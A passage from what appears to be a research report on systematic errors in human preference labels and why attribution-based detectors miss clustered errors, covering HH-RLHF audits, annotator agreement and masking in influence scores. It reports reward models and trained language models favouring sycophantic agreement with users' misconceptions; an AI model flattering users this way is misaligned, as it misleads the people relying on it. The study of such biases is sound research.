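The result doesn't transfer directly to preference labels. The test compares the full distribution of labels in each cluster, so its result depends on both how often workers are wrong and which wrong class they choose. Only the first applies to a choice between two responses. The clustering of errors in CIFAR-10N is more relevant, but the effect is smaller.

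Some of the "errors" in CIFAR-100N are also debatable. In photos of a man holding a flatfish, the original label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Both are in the picture, so "man" is wrong only by the standard of the original dataset.

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10N, human label errors lowered test accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points more than artificial errors with the same rates of confusion between classes. On CIFAR-100N, the gap was 1.2 points. Networks also memorised the human errors more easily, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

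More realistic artificial errors are difficult to produce. One technique is to train a network on clean data and add errors where its predictions are wrong. Li and Zhu object that this simulates neural networks' mistakes rather than people's. The same objection would apply to an experiment that used a reward model to choose which preference labels to flip.

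## Systematic errors measured in human preference data

Preference labels rarely have a clear correct answer, unlike labels for photos. Most measurements therefore compare people's labels with other people's, and researchers have to infer the errors from the disagreements.

### Agreement between annotators, with experts and with oneself

Two people who compare AI responses usually choose the same one 70–80% of the time. For example, the InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and the annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. Experts don't necessarily agree more often. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The margins of error overlap, but the researchers were clearly not much more consistent than the labelers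 they were checking.

Agreement rates depend heavily on how a study treats ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas instead of chat responses. Two annotators gave the same answer 44.0% of the time and picked opposite sides only 10.0% of the time. In the other 46.0% of cases, one called a tie and the other picked a side. *SocialArena* (2026) offered four possible answers. All three annotators agreed on 39% of samples and two of the three on 53%, so two annotators picked at random would match 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed.

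Zhang and colleagues measured how often annotators disagreed in two datasets, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. At least two annotators favoured different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

People are more consistent when their preferences are strong. When the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements after three days, they again chose a response they had called "much better" in 34 of 46 cases. They did so for "slightly better" in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from a coin flip. An audit of HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also supports using stated strength as a sign of whether another annotator will agree, though not as a calibrated probability.

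Preference labels also depend on whether annotators are asked to rate responses or rank them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two responses conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons. If the two ratings always differed, chance alone would produce conflicts in only 50%, so many of the conflicts probably involve equal ratings.

### Where "20 to 40 percent" comes from

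The often-quoted estimate that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected noise rates from earlier papers. Its only figure for human annotators is 19–37%. The others are for AI judges and reward models, so they don't measure errors in human labels.

The human figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 questions. The paper measured how often these people agreed with each other, not how often they were wrong. They agreed just over 80% of the time, and the 19% is the remaining disagreement. The 37% appears to come from also counting a tie as a disagreement with a vote for either side.

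Two people also disagree more often than either one makes an error, because a single wrong label is enough to make them disagree. If all annotators are equally accurate and make errors independently, the agreement formula used earlier for annotators A, B and C gives an error rate of 11% for 81% agreement, and 16% for the InstructGPT contractors' 72.6%. The true rates could be lower if some disagreements are matters of taste, or higher if annotators share mistakes.

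Rechecking a random sample of labels is more direct, but a small sample gives an imprecise error rate. Min and colleagues found 13 wrong labels in the 100 they checked from HH-RLHF, which is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 21%.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked four open preference datasets with an independent reward model. The model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining 20–30% isn't a human error rate, because many of the labels came from GPT-4 or from averaged scores, and the reward model also makes mistakes.

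Gao and colleagues also trained language models on labels with added noise. Below a 30% noise rate, adding another ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. They concluded that the rate of noise matters and the type doesn't. However, none of their three types of noise favoured a particular feature of the responses, so the conclusion doesn't cover a bias such as a preference for longer responses.

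### An audit of HH-RLHF

The most detailed study of unreliable labels is by Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* They compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models that had been trained on other data:

| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | All |
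|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1–3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4–7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows add up to the paper's headline figure, that over 25% of the labels are unreliable. To find out why, the researchers drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups and had three new annotators judge every pair and explain their choices. These annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, which the original annotators could not. The researchers then sorted the problem cases by cause:

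| Cause | No reward model agreed, and the new majority reversed the label | The new majority called both responses bad | The new annotators were split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake in the original label | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
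| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The original annotator made a clear mistake by choosing a response that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

Clear mistakes are much rarer than 25%. Even if every label that no reward model supported were a problem case, 64% of that group would be only 4.6% of the dataset. The other groups contain some mistakes too, but most of their problem cases involve taste or a forced choice between two bad responses. (Yeh and colleagues later describe the 64% as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group, which their own table doesn't support.)

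The audit can also miss biases that annotators and reward models share. All eight models will tend to agree with the labels such a bias produces, so those labels will tend to look like the most reliable in the dataset.

Yeh and colleagues used these results to clean the data. They reversed the labels that no reward model supported, removed the harmlessness labels that only one to three supported, and kept the rest. They then trained Llama 3 8B separately on the cleaned and original data. GPT-4o judged the response from the model trained on cleaned data to be at least as good on 77% of 100 prompts, a higher rate than any of ten other cleaning methods achieved.

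Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the data. If the cleaning also removed difficult pairs from the test set, some of that gain comes from an easier test. The 77% doesn't prove that the reversed labels were wrong, because GPT-4o may share the reward models' preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that attempts at filtering generally made the reward model less accurate.

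### Preference for agreement with the user

Researchers have found evidence of sycophancy, or inappropriate agreement with the user, in both human labels and trained models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They used a logistic regression to predict the human label from these features. With the others held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

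Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers compared a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected and explained it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers did not hold these beliefs and could not look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, the response had probably persuaded them rather than flattered them.

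In the study, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a response endorsing a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsing response above a full explanation 45% of the time. Its training data included AI-generated labels, so these are not human error rates.

A larger study has since found a weaker effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each response agreed with a claim made by the user, and whether the claim was valid. They applied this to human labels from three datasets:

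| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Chosen response agrees less | Gap | Gap when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. These comparisons don't control for length or general quality, whereas the regression by Sharma and colleagues partly does. The Chatbot Arena result still looks like a real bias, at least on moral questions.

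Some of the differences may come from who the annotators were and how they judged answers. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF crowdworkers imagined that they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values. A bias measured in one dataset may therefore be absent from another.

### Preference for an assertive tone

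Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested people directly. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer in a hesitant or an assertive tone, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The workers' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 responses themselves:

| Tone | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
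|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, but the difference is large.

These workers were looking for errors, not choosing between responses. Other workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68). This could mean that a confident tone raises ratings, or that better responses sound more confident. Factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals to answer did.

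Evidence that models learn this bias from training is only preliminary. Llama 2 13B, trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses had similar quality ratings.

### Length, formatting and display position

Human annotators in the same study rated longer responses higher until the responses became repetitive. We can't infer from this how many labels are wrong, because longer answers are often more useful.

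Annotators also disagree about length and formatting. Among the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined, length contributed to 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting contributed to 20% and 32%. Because some annotators like headings and lists and others don't, a dataset can contain strong individual tastes that partly cancel out on average. The list experiment in *From Lists to Emojis* showed what biased labels do to a reward model, but the researchers made those labels themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that human annotators have the same bias.

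There is little evidence on whether display position biases human annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators stayed highly consistent when they saw the same pairs again in reverse order. However, they were rating how similar the two responses were, and a habit of favouring the response on the left would hardly affect similarity ratings.

AI judges do have a position bias. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1 favoured whichever response came first in 75% of cases and GPT-4 in 30%, although the responses were deliberately very similar. A newer model has the same problem. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, reversing the order left Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts on significance and clarity unchanged only 72–76% of the time.

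### Annotators who use AI

It is unclear how many paid annotators ask an AI model which response is better. If many do, their labels will look more reliable than they are, because AI models agree with each other more often than people do. In *TaP*, language models agreed on more than 90% of pairs, well above the rate for people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave exactly the same answer 82.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for two people.

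This agreement can hide a shared error. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared ordinary responses with ones that used personal information about them. With standard instructions for using that information, they preferred the personalised response in 38.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 41.9%. AI judges and reward models chose the personalised response substantially more often than the participants. An AI judge that had the same personal information predicted the participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. An annotator who copied such a judge would add a consistent bias towards personalisation and still pass a check based on agreement.

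### Which datasets identify annotators

The annotator models described earlier need a record of who made each label, and having several labels for each pair also helps. Public datasets differ in both respects. In PRISM, released in 2024, about 1,500 people rated the responses they received in their own conversations with language models.

| Dataset | People who judged each pair | Code for each annotator |
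|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Four | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Several | No |
| PRISM | One | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena (2023 release) | One | Yes |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | One for most pairs | Yes |
| HH-RLHF | One | No |

MultiPref is the only one of these datasets with both annotator codes and several labels on every pair, so it is the best suited to such models. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally included only combined labels, but Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ones. The HelpSteer datasets show which pairs people disagree on, but not whether the same person gave many of the unusual labels. PRISM links each person's ratings, but it can't show which responses people disagree on because only one person rated each response.

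Yeh and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues, and Min and colleagues all examined HH-RLHF, which has neither. Nobody can therefore tell from the public data whether its wrong labels come from a few careless annotators or from everyone.

### How much of the error is structured?

One rough test for systematic errors is whether majority voting helps as much as it would if labelers' errors were independent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single labelers agreed with the researchers on 72% of shared comparisons, and the majority of three labelers did on 77%. Suppose that all errors are independent and that researchers agree with each other 73% of the time. The agreement formula then gives an accuracy of 84% for researchers and 82% for labelers, so a majority of three labelers should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The measured 77% is close to this, so there is little sign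 of mistakes that labelers shared and researchers avoided. However, the percentages come from different subsets and are uncertain by several points, and this test can't detect mistakes that both groups shared.

The best-measured bias, a preference for agreement, also looks small in HH-RLHF as a whole. Among pairs in which the user made a claim, reversing 5.3% of the labels would close the 10.6-point gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. Such pairs made up about 36% of those they sampled. If agreeable responses are no better than others on average, the preference for agreement therefore accounts for a net 2 in every 100 labels, compared with the 13 in 100 that reviewers judged wrong. Some of the agreement was appropriate, so the real share is probably lower. Preferences for length, tone and formatting would add to the share of labels explained by bias, but nobody has measured by how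 much.

Structured error seems to dominate in judgments of factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues combined several crowdworkers' answers for each response, which should have corrected most independent mistakes. But among responses written without an instruction about tone, the crowdworkers found errors in only about a fifth as many as the researchers did. The majority of crowdworkers apparently missed the error in most responses that contained one, as happened with the misleading pairs described earlier.

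## Why systematic errors can escape attribution scores

Attribution scores come from a model trained on the same labels they are used to check. Randomly flipped labels still stand out, because each one usually contradicts most labels on similar pairs. But if most labels on some kind of pair share an error, the model learns the error, and the correct labels stand out instead. A simple model of the training data shows when this reversal happens.

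### One cell of similar pairs

A cell is a set of similar pairs. Suppose a cell has n pairs with one label each, and a share f of those labels are wrong. Suppose also that the reward model can't distinguish the pairs, so the difference in reward between the better and worse responses is the same in all of them, and that labels in other cells don't affect this difference. Training then brings the predicted probability that annotators prefer the better response to 1 − f.

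The residual, which is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice, is therefore 1 − f for a wrong label and f for a right one. Each label adds f(1 − f) to the curvature of the loss, so the whole cell adds nf(1 − f). Self-influence is the squared residual divided by this total:

wrong label: (1 − f)² / (nf(1 − f)) = (1 − f) / (nf)

right label: f² / (nf(1 − f)) = f / (n(1 − f))

On this scale, the score estimates how much a label's own loss would rise if the team removed the label and retrained. For a cell of 100 pairs, the formulas give these values:

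| Share wrong | Self-influence, wrong label | Self-influence, right label | Ratio | Loss, wrong label | Loss, right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0011 | 81 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.0233 | 0.0043 | 5.4 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.0043 | 0.0233 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.20 |

The ratio is ((1 − f)/f)², so it falls quickly as f, the fraction of wrong labels, rises. When f is one half, the score can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, and above one half a detector flags the correct labels instead of the wrong ones. Ranking by loss fails at the same point because both scores depend on whether a label contradicts the prediction.

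A pattern alone therefore does not hide the errors. Jørgensen and colleagues planted only one kind of error, nines relabelled as fours, but at an error rate of 20% the ratio is still 16, which fits their detector's success. In the earlier length-bias example, where 30% of labels are wrong on one kind of pair and 5% on the other, every wrong label would also rank above every right one.

In real data, pairs in the same cell can differ in leverage. When 30% of a cell's labels are wrong, a correct label outranks a wrong one if its pair has six times the leverage. Scores also depend on cell size. In an evenly split cell of only 10 pairs, every label scores 0.10, slightly more than the wrong labels in the first row of the table.

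Using several models doesn't change the threshold if they all learn the same cell average. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), Brodley and Friedl trained several algorithms by cross-validation and discarded a label when most, or all, of them predicted a different one. Their analysis of the majority vote assumes that the algorithms' errors are independent. If every algorithm reproduces the same wrong labels, the vote is no better at finding them than a single algorithm.

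### The same error rate, spread out or packed together

Take 7,000 labels in 70 cells of 100 pairs, with 700 labels wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, every cell has 10% errors and self-influence ranks all 700 at the top. Now pack the same 700 errors into ten cells, where 70% of the labels are wrong, and leave the other 60 cells clean:

| Place in the ranking | Where the labels are | Self-influence | Labels |
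|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | The ten bad cells | 0.0233 | All right |
| 301–1,000 | The ten bad cells | 0.0043 | All wrong |
| 1,001–7,000 | The 60 clean cells | 0 | All right |

The score ranks the labels in the ten bad cells above all the others, but within those cells it ranks the right labels above the wrong ones. The top 4.3% of the list therefore contains no errors, even though the AUROC is still 0.95 because each wrong label outranks 6,000 of the 6,300 right ones.

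Acting on this ranking without a human check would make things worse. If a team deletes the top 300 labels, the ten cells become unanimous, and their 700 wrong labels score zero once the model is retrained. If the team reverses the 300 labels instead, the dataset has 1,000 errors. Human reviewers who don't share the bias would see that the flagged labels are right. They might also notice that these labels all come from a few kinds of pair and check the neighbouring labels, which they would have no reason to do if they knew only the detector's precision.

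The AUROC of 0.95 also depends on the clean cells being clear-cut. Suppose the two responses are equally good in 30 of the 60 clean cells, so annotators split evenly and neither choice is wrong. Those 3,000 labels each score 0.01, which is higher than the wrong labels in the bad cells, and the AUROC drops to 0.48. Preference data contains many close calls, so this case is probably more realistic.

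A few scattered errors can make the detector look better than it is. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 pairs, 82 of the 100 misleading pairs had wrong labels, as did 18 of the other 900. With cells of equal size, self-influence ranks the 18 scattered errors first, then the 18 right labels from the misleading pairs, then the 82 systematic errors. This ranking has an AUROC of 0.98. A team that checks the top 18 labels finds that all of them are wrong and may conclude that the method works, even though none of them is a systematic error.

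### Validation labels with and without the bias

Validation influence can get past the threshold because it brings in outside information. Suppose a trusted validation label covers a pair in the cell. Its residual is f, and a wrong training label pulls the margin the opposite way with a residual of 1 − f. The influence of the wrong label is therefore

f(1 − f) / (nf(1 − f)) = 1/n,

whatever the value of f. A right training label scores −f/(n(1 − f)), which is always negative. The sign separates right from wrong even in a cell where 90% of the labels are wrong.

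Labels in a cell that the validation set misses still score zero. If a team draws 100 trusted pairs at random from 70 equally common cells, it has a 24% chance of missing any given cell.

The result changes if the validation labels come from the same annotators. Let g be the share of validation labels in the cell that are wrong. The right ones pull towards the better response with a residual of f, and the wrong ones pull away from it with a residual of 1 − f. The average pull is

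(1 − g)f − g(1 − f) = f − g.

Multiplying the trusted scores by (f − g)/f gives the general result. For a cell of 100 training pairs with 70% errors:

| Validation labels wrong | Score of a wrong training label | Score of a right training label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.0100 | −0.0233 |
| 60% | +0.0014 | −0.0033 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 84% | −0.0020 | +0.0046 |

When the validation labels have the same error rate as the training labels, the average validation gradient is zero, and so is every attribution score. This happens because training ends where the average training gradient is zero, and labels drawn in the same way have nearly the same average gradient. It happens at any error rate, so validation influence can't detect even uniform random flips if the validation set contains them at the same rate. In a finite sample, the average validation gradient is only approximately zero. With 20 validation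 labels in the cell, the share of wrong ones has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so which training labels look harmful depends on chance.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) explains that random errors produce gradients in many directions that largely average out, while structured errors consistently push the model towards the wrong answer. In its experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.65% with unstructured noise and 33.39% with structured noise. By the end of training, the model has already learned the structured errors, so its predictions no longer conflict with validation labels that contain the same errors.

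Brodley and Friedl warned of the same problem in ordinary cross-validation. If one mechanism labelled all the data, they wrote, high accuracy on held-out examples may mean that a method has fitted the systematic noise very well. Chong and colleagues later found that a language model trained on crowd labels for the parts of speech in tweets scored 89.3% on test labels from the crowd, but only 82.0% on labels from experts.

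The last row of the table describes a validation set with more of the bias than the training data. A careful team could build one by accident if it collects five independent labels for each validation pair and keeps the majority vote. In a cell where each annotator is wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 84% of the time. Keeping only the unanimous pairs raises the figure to 99%. The influence scores then mark the wrong training labels as helpful and the right ones as harmful. Steps that remove independent mistakes from a validation set can therefore make it worse at finding shared ones.

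### Masking among grouped outliers

Statisticians have studied a version of this problem in regression for decades. *Outliagnostics* (2019) defines masking as the case where a second outlier looks unusual only once the first is removed. In swamping, an ordinary point looks like an outlier only because a real outlier is present. Both happen when 70% of the labels in a cell are wrong. The wrong labels hide one another and make the correct ones look suspect.

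Masking occurs because least squares moves the fitted line towards a group of outliers, which leaves them with small residuals. *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage* (2016) illustrates this with a well-known set of 25 points, three of them true outliers. After a least-squares fit, an ordinary point has the largest residual. On an influence-based index, one of the three outliers scores 0.35 by itself, about half as much as the top-scoring ordinary point. As a group, the three score 1.07, more than anything else in the data.

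Swamping can be just as severe. In one simulation from *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016), a leave-one-out test flagged almost all ordinary points when it should have flagged 5% of them.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether current methods can find such groups. The researchers generated 1,000 points with a downward slope and added ten more far to the right and higher up. These ten points, 1% of the data, changed the overall slope from −0.99 to +0.52. The researchers then used each method to look for the ten points whose removal would make the slope negative again. Influence functions selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and removing those ten left the slope positive. Computing the exact effect of removing each point separately failed in the same way, so the approximation was not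 the only cause of the failure.

They also proved that masking can be extreme. As two outliers move away from the rest of the data together, the sum of their separate effects on the slope shrinks to zero, because either one is enough to keep the fitted line nearly unchanged. The effect of removing both does not shrink. For example, if the other points have a slope of −1 and the outliers lie near a line with a slope of +1, removing both changes the slope by about 2.

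Huang and colleagues repeatedly removed the point with the largest effect and refitted the model, which worked in all their realistic tests with groups of outliers. This method doesn't carry over directly to preference labels. In the cell with 70 wrong labels and 30 right ones, the label with the highest self-influence is always a right one. Each removal therefore increases the share of wrong labels, and after 30 rounds only wrong labels remain. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying the change they were looking for, a reversed slope. A team that already suspects a length bias, for example, can do the same by looking for the labels that most raise the scores of long responses.

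### The influence of a whole group

Influence functions offer a fast but approximate way to check a suspected group as a whole, which seems a natural answer to masking. They estimate the effect of removing the group on a prediction by adding up the estimates for its members. The formula assumes a tiny change to the data, so it may be inaccurate when a whole group is removed.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues compared influence estimates with actual retraining. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups in each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most groups were made up of related examples, such as those with similar features or gradients. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small. The correlation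 was lower, at 0.77 to 0.86, when each group contained the examples one crowdworker had written for a dataset about whether sentences agree or contradict each other.

The cell model explains the underestimate. With 70 wrong labels and 30 right ones, the better response has a margin of −0.85. Removing one wrong label raises the margin by about 1/70, or 0.014, so adding up the estimates suggests that a team must remove 60 wrong labels to bring it to zero. The team only needs to remove 40, since that leaves 30 labels on each side. The sum is too low because it doesn't account for how each removal increases the effect of the remaining labels on the margin.

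Koh and colleagues derived a correction for removing identical copies of one example. In the cell, it divides the estimate by the share of labels that remain. For 40 removals, the correction changes the estimated rise from 0.57 to 0.95, and the actual rise is 0.85.

If a team removes all the wrong labels in a cell, the correction factor is 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the cell's labels removed. The factor is 1.1 for a cell with 10% errors and 3.3 for one with 70%. The uncorrected estimate is a rise of 1 in the margin in both cases, so it understates the effect most where the errors are most concentrated.

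The number of near-duplicates can matter even more in linear regression. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that removing c copies of a point has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage of a single copy. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09, removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one, instead of ten times. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which removing two points that each have a large effect changes the prediction less than removing only one of them.

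A later correction, from Rubinstein and Hopkins's *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), helps with individual examples but not with cells. It divides each example's estimate by 1 minus its leverage. On image, text and audio data, this brought the estimates close to the results of retraining, including for models with more parameters than training examples, where ordinary influence functions do badly. When Rubinstein and Hopkins planted mislabelled images one at a time, the rescaled estimates predicted the effect of removing each image much more accurately than ordinary influence functions did.

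In a cell of 100 pairs, however, every label has a leverage of 0.01 on their scale, so the correction multiplies every score by 1.01 without changing the ranking. The proof that the correction is accurate for groups assumes that different examples have nearly unrelated gradients, but the gradients of labels in the same cell point in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions.

The high correlations that Koh and colleagues found are still encouraging for comparing groups, since ranking groups doesn't require accurate effect sizes. But the correlations come from logistic regressions, and the researchers constructed counterexamples in which the influence estimate and a more accurate one had opposite signs. Someone also has to decide which labels form a group before adding up their scores.

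### Where the cell model is too simple

In the cell model, training fits the average of each cell and then stops. A large network can go on to memorise individual labels, which makes even a small minority of errors hard to find. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained two image networks on the noisiest human labels in CIFAR-10N until they had fitted at least 99% of the wrong ones. Self-influence had an AUROC of 0.75 for one network and 0.73 for the other. When the researchers moved 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to a similar class, the AUROC was 0.58, barely better than guessing. The cell model would have predicted that self-influence would succeed here, because 40% is less than half. Across nine text-classification settings, the average AUROC was 0.56.

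Stopping training early avoids much of this damage. After only two passes through the CIFAR-10N data, ranking the labels by loss gave an AUROC of 0.98. Li and colleagues explain that training fits the features many examples share before it fits the peculiarities of a few. Early stopping is therefore unlikely to help in a cell where most labels are wrong, because most of the examples there share the error.

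Their own method still has an AUROC above 0.95 on CIFAR-10N after the network has memorised the labels. It discards the size of each gradient, which shrinks as the network fits the label, and keeps only the pattern of which parameters the gradient would change most. It then tests whether that pattern fits another class better than the labelled one. This probably won't work for preference labels in its current form, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the gradient's sign but leaves the pattern unchanged. The two classes, left and right, also have no typical pattern when the responses are in random order.

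An imperfect fit also affects validation influence. If the model gives the worse response a probability q, the average pull of the validation labels is q − g instead of f − g. Suppose 70% of the training labels and 70% of the validation labels in a cell are wrong. If training stops when q is 0.6, the wrong labels look helpful. If the model becomes overconfident and q reaches 0.8, they correctly look harmful. But the same overconfidence makes right labels look harmful in ordinary cells, where most labels are right. When the same annotators provide the validation labels, the sign of the influence therefore depends on whether the model is underconfident or overconfident, not on which labels are wrong.

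Reward models also start with knowledge from pretraining, which could counteract the annotators' bias. Suppose this knowledge is worth 50 extra correct labels in the cell with 70 wrong and 30 right. The better response then has 80 of 150 votes, and the wrong labels stand out again, though only by a ratio of 1.3. This effect shrinks as labels accumulate. With 700 wrong and 300 right, the same 50 extra labels give the better response only a third of the votes. Chong and colleagues found that pretraining gave only limited protection against human errors, and that models trained on crowd labels quickly drifted towards the crowd's mistakes. A pretrained model may also share the annotators' bias, which would hide the errors further.

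Finally, the reward model cannot detect some patterns. Suppose the ten bad cells and the 60 clean ones differed only in which response was longer, and the reward model had no way to measure length. It would treat all 7,000 pairs as one cell with 10% errors, and every wrong label would stand out by a ratio of 81. A less capable model can therefore detect errors better. George and colleagues list a model's inability to capture the structure of the noise as one reason detectors fail. The cell model suggests that this inability helps, provided the reward model can still learn which response is better. Language models can easily detect length, so a team would have to remove its effect deliberately.

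The reward model's input usually doesn't include the annotator's identity. In the earlier example of annotator-specific error, one annotator is wrong 55% of the time, but the wrong labels are as easy to find as uniform random flips because the team assigns pairs at random. If the team instead gives that annotator all the questions on one topic, 55% of the labels on that topic are wrong, and self-influence starts to flag the correct ones.

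## Experiments with realistic errors in other kinds of labelled data

One could measure how much harder realistic errors are to find than random ones by planting both in the same data, at the same rate, and searching for them with the same attribution method. Each published experiment does part of this. The experiments use photos, search queries, tweets and customer records, which usually have clearer right answers than preference labels.

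### Class swaps at a matched error rate

Pulastya, Nuti and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Quality of the Datasets by Identifying Mislabeled Samples*, matched the error rates. They planted two kinds of error in standard image datasets. Random errors moved an image to any other class. Systematic errors moved it to the next class on a fixed list, so every mislabelled 3 became a 4. One of the detectors was LabelFix, Müller and Markert's loss-based method. Its precision was:

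| Data | Labels wrong | Random errors | Class swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The gap is small when few labels are wrong and large when 40% are. In CIFAR-10, random errors at that rate are spread over nine wrong classes, so each wrong class gets about 4% of the labels and the right class keeps 60%. Swaps put all 40% in one wrong class, which is close to an even split with the right class.

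Each preference label has only one possible wrong value, so even a random flip always produces that value. Errors can be concentrated only if they fall on particular kinds of pair. The swaps are also arbitrary (people rarely mistake a 3 for a 4), and LabelFix doesn't use attribution.

### Errors made by labelling rules

George and colleagues tested self-influence, TracIn and eight other detectors on labelling errors that depend on an example's content. They took 19 text and tabular datasets with known labels and replaced those labels with ones produced by automatic rules. A rule might mark every comment that contains a link as spam. Each new label came from a vote among several rules, and the researchers dropped examples that no rule covered. The errors cluster where the rules fail or disagree. In the YouTube dataset, the rules mislabelled 22% of one class and 4% of the other.

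For comparison, the researchers gave each of the same training examples a 30% chance of receiving a random label. They then deleted the labels that each detector scored as least reliable, retrained a model and measured its loss on test data. The retrained models usually had higher loss when the errors came from rules than when they were random. The results with random errors also had no clear correlation with the results with rule errors across combinations of detector and dataset. George and colleagues therefore question whether tests with random errors predict how well a detector will work in practice.

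However, they did not match the error rates. A random label can be the same as the original, so in the 15 datasets with two classes only about 15% of labels were wrong. The rules mislabelled between 3% and 50% of each dataset, and produced more errors than the random labels in 13 of the 19 datasets. Some of the extra difficulty may come from having more errors, and the wide range of error rates could hide a correlation.

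The comparison is also based on the retrained models rather than on how many errors the detectors found. George and colleagues report only a mild correlation between a detector's AUROC and the quality of the model trained on the data it cleaned. A detector's ability to rank errors may therefore carry over from random to realistic errors better than these results suggest.

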